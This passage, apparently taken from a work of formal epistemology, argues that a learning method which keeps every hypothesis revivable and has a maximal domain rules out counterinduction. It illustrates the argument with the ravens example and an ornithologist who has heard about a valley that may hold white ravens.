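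This objection does not defeat the case against counterinduction, which does not need the notion of smallness. The first step of the proof used only the fact that, as long as Yes remains possible, some further data compatible with Yes would lead M to output Yes. We could require this for every hypothesis instead of convergence almost everywhere. Together with stability and a maximal domain, this requirement yields the same theorem about ravens.

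This requirement is easier to defend. A method that violates it has ruled out an answer that may still be true, regardless of any later evidence for that answer. A method without a maximal domain fails to converge to the truth in some worlds where another method would succeed, and it succeeds nowhere that the other fails. These reasons justify answering Yes for someone with no information about where white ravens might be, but they don't imply that a hidden white raven is unlikely or unimportant. The ornithologist who has heard about the valley also needs her credences.
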